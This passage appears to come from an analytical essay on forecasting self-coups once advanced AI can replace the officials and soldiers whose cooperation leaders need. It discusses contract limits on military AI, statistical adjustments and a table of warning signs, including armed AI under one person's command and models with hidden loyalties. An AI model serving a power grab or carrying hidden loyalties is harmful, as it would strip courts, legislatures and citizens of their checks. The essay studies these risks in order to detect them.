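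The limits were also purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, and it could not alter a model or shut it down after delivery. A company can refuse to sign a contract or train the next model, but it may be unable to stop a leader from misusing a model it has already delivered.

### What could go wrong in forecasts

Zhu's finding that 77% of attempts to overstay succeeded comes from a period when leaders needed many people to cooperate, as do the cases from Lima and Seoul. If AI replaces some of those people, past refusals to cooperate will become a poor guide to whether an attempt would fail.

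If advanced AI made self-coups more likely to succeed, forecasters would be slow to notice. They would need about 20 attempts for a good chance of distinguishing an 80% success rate from a 50% one. At Goldsmith's rate of two or three self-coups a year, that would take about eight years. In practice it would take much longer, because only attempts in countries with advanced AI would count.

Familiar predictors could also become less reliable. Rich democracies have rarely broken down, but rich countries may be the first to automate their armies and civil services, so a model trained on past cases could produce its most confident forecasts for the countries where those cases are least relevant.

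One way to allow for this is to combine an old estimate with a guess about a changed world:

$$P = (1-w)\,p_{\text{old}} + w\,p_{\text{new}}$$

Here $w$ is the probability that AI has made the old relationships unreliable. Treisman's V-Dem estimate for the United States gives $p_{\text{old}}$ as 0.07% a year. If $w$ is 10% and the risk in the changed world is 1% a year, the combined estimate is 0.16%, more than double the original. Most of the combined estimate comes from $w$ and the risk in the changed world. Forecasters can't get either number from existing datasets, so they should state their assumptions openly.

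Annual data may be too slow as well. Hungary's democracy took eight years to break down, which left time for several V-Dem releases. If AI let a leader do the same in one year, democracy could break down before the next release. A faster decline would cross V-Dem's threshold sooner, but still too late to give warning.

### What to measure

V-Dem's scores for legislative and judicial constraints should remain useful. Legislators can fund military AI or attach conditions to it, and Judge Lin's ruling shows that a court can still block a president's orders to agencies. But the same score may indicate less protection than before. A court ruling restrains a president only if those who carry out policy obey the court, and an automated agency might be set up to obey the president instead.

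Term-limit dates and changes to amendment procedures should remain useful for forecasting, but a president's popularity and relations with senior officers may matter less if AI lets him keep or expand his power with fewer people's help.

Forecasters would also need observations that the current datasets do not collect.

| What to record | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Command rules for armed AI systems | One person can direct enough of them to seize the capital |
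| AI's share of police, tax and election work | No human has to approve a sensitive order |
| Suppliers of military AI | One company provides most of the systems |
| AI available to courts and legislators | It is much weaker than the president's, or the president can cut it off |
| Contract terms | The government removes limits or punishes suppliers that insist on them |
| Tests for hidden loyalties | Independent testers cannot examine the model or its training data |

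Some of this information is public and easy to date. For example, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon on January 9, 2026, to put "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts. Command rules for weapons are more likely to be secret. Governments also have ordinary reasons to automate work and change contracts, and nobody yet knows how often these signs would be false alarms.

Until there are cases to learn from, forecasters could estimate each country's chance of a successful self-coup by 2035 twice, first assuming that one person can direct its armed AI systems and then assuming that several officials must approve orders to those systems. The gap between the two estimates would show how much weight a forecaster gives the argument, and observers could check over time which condition applied.
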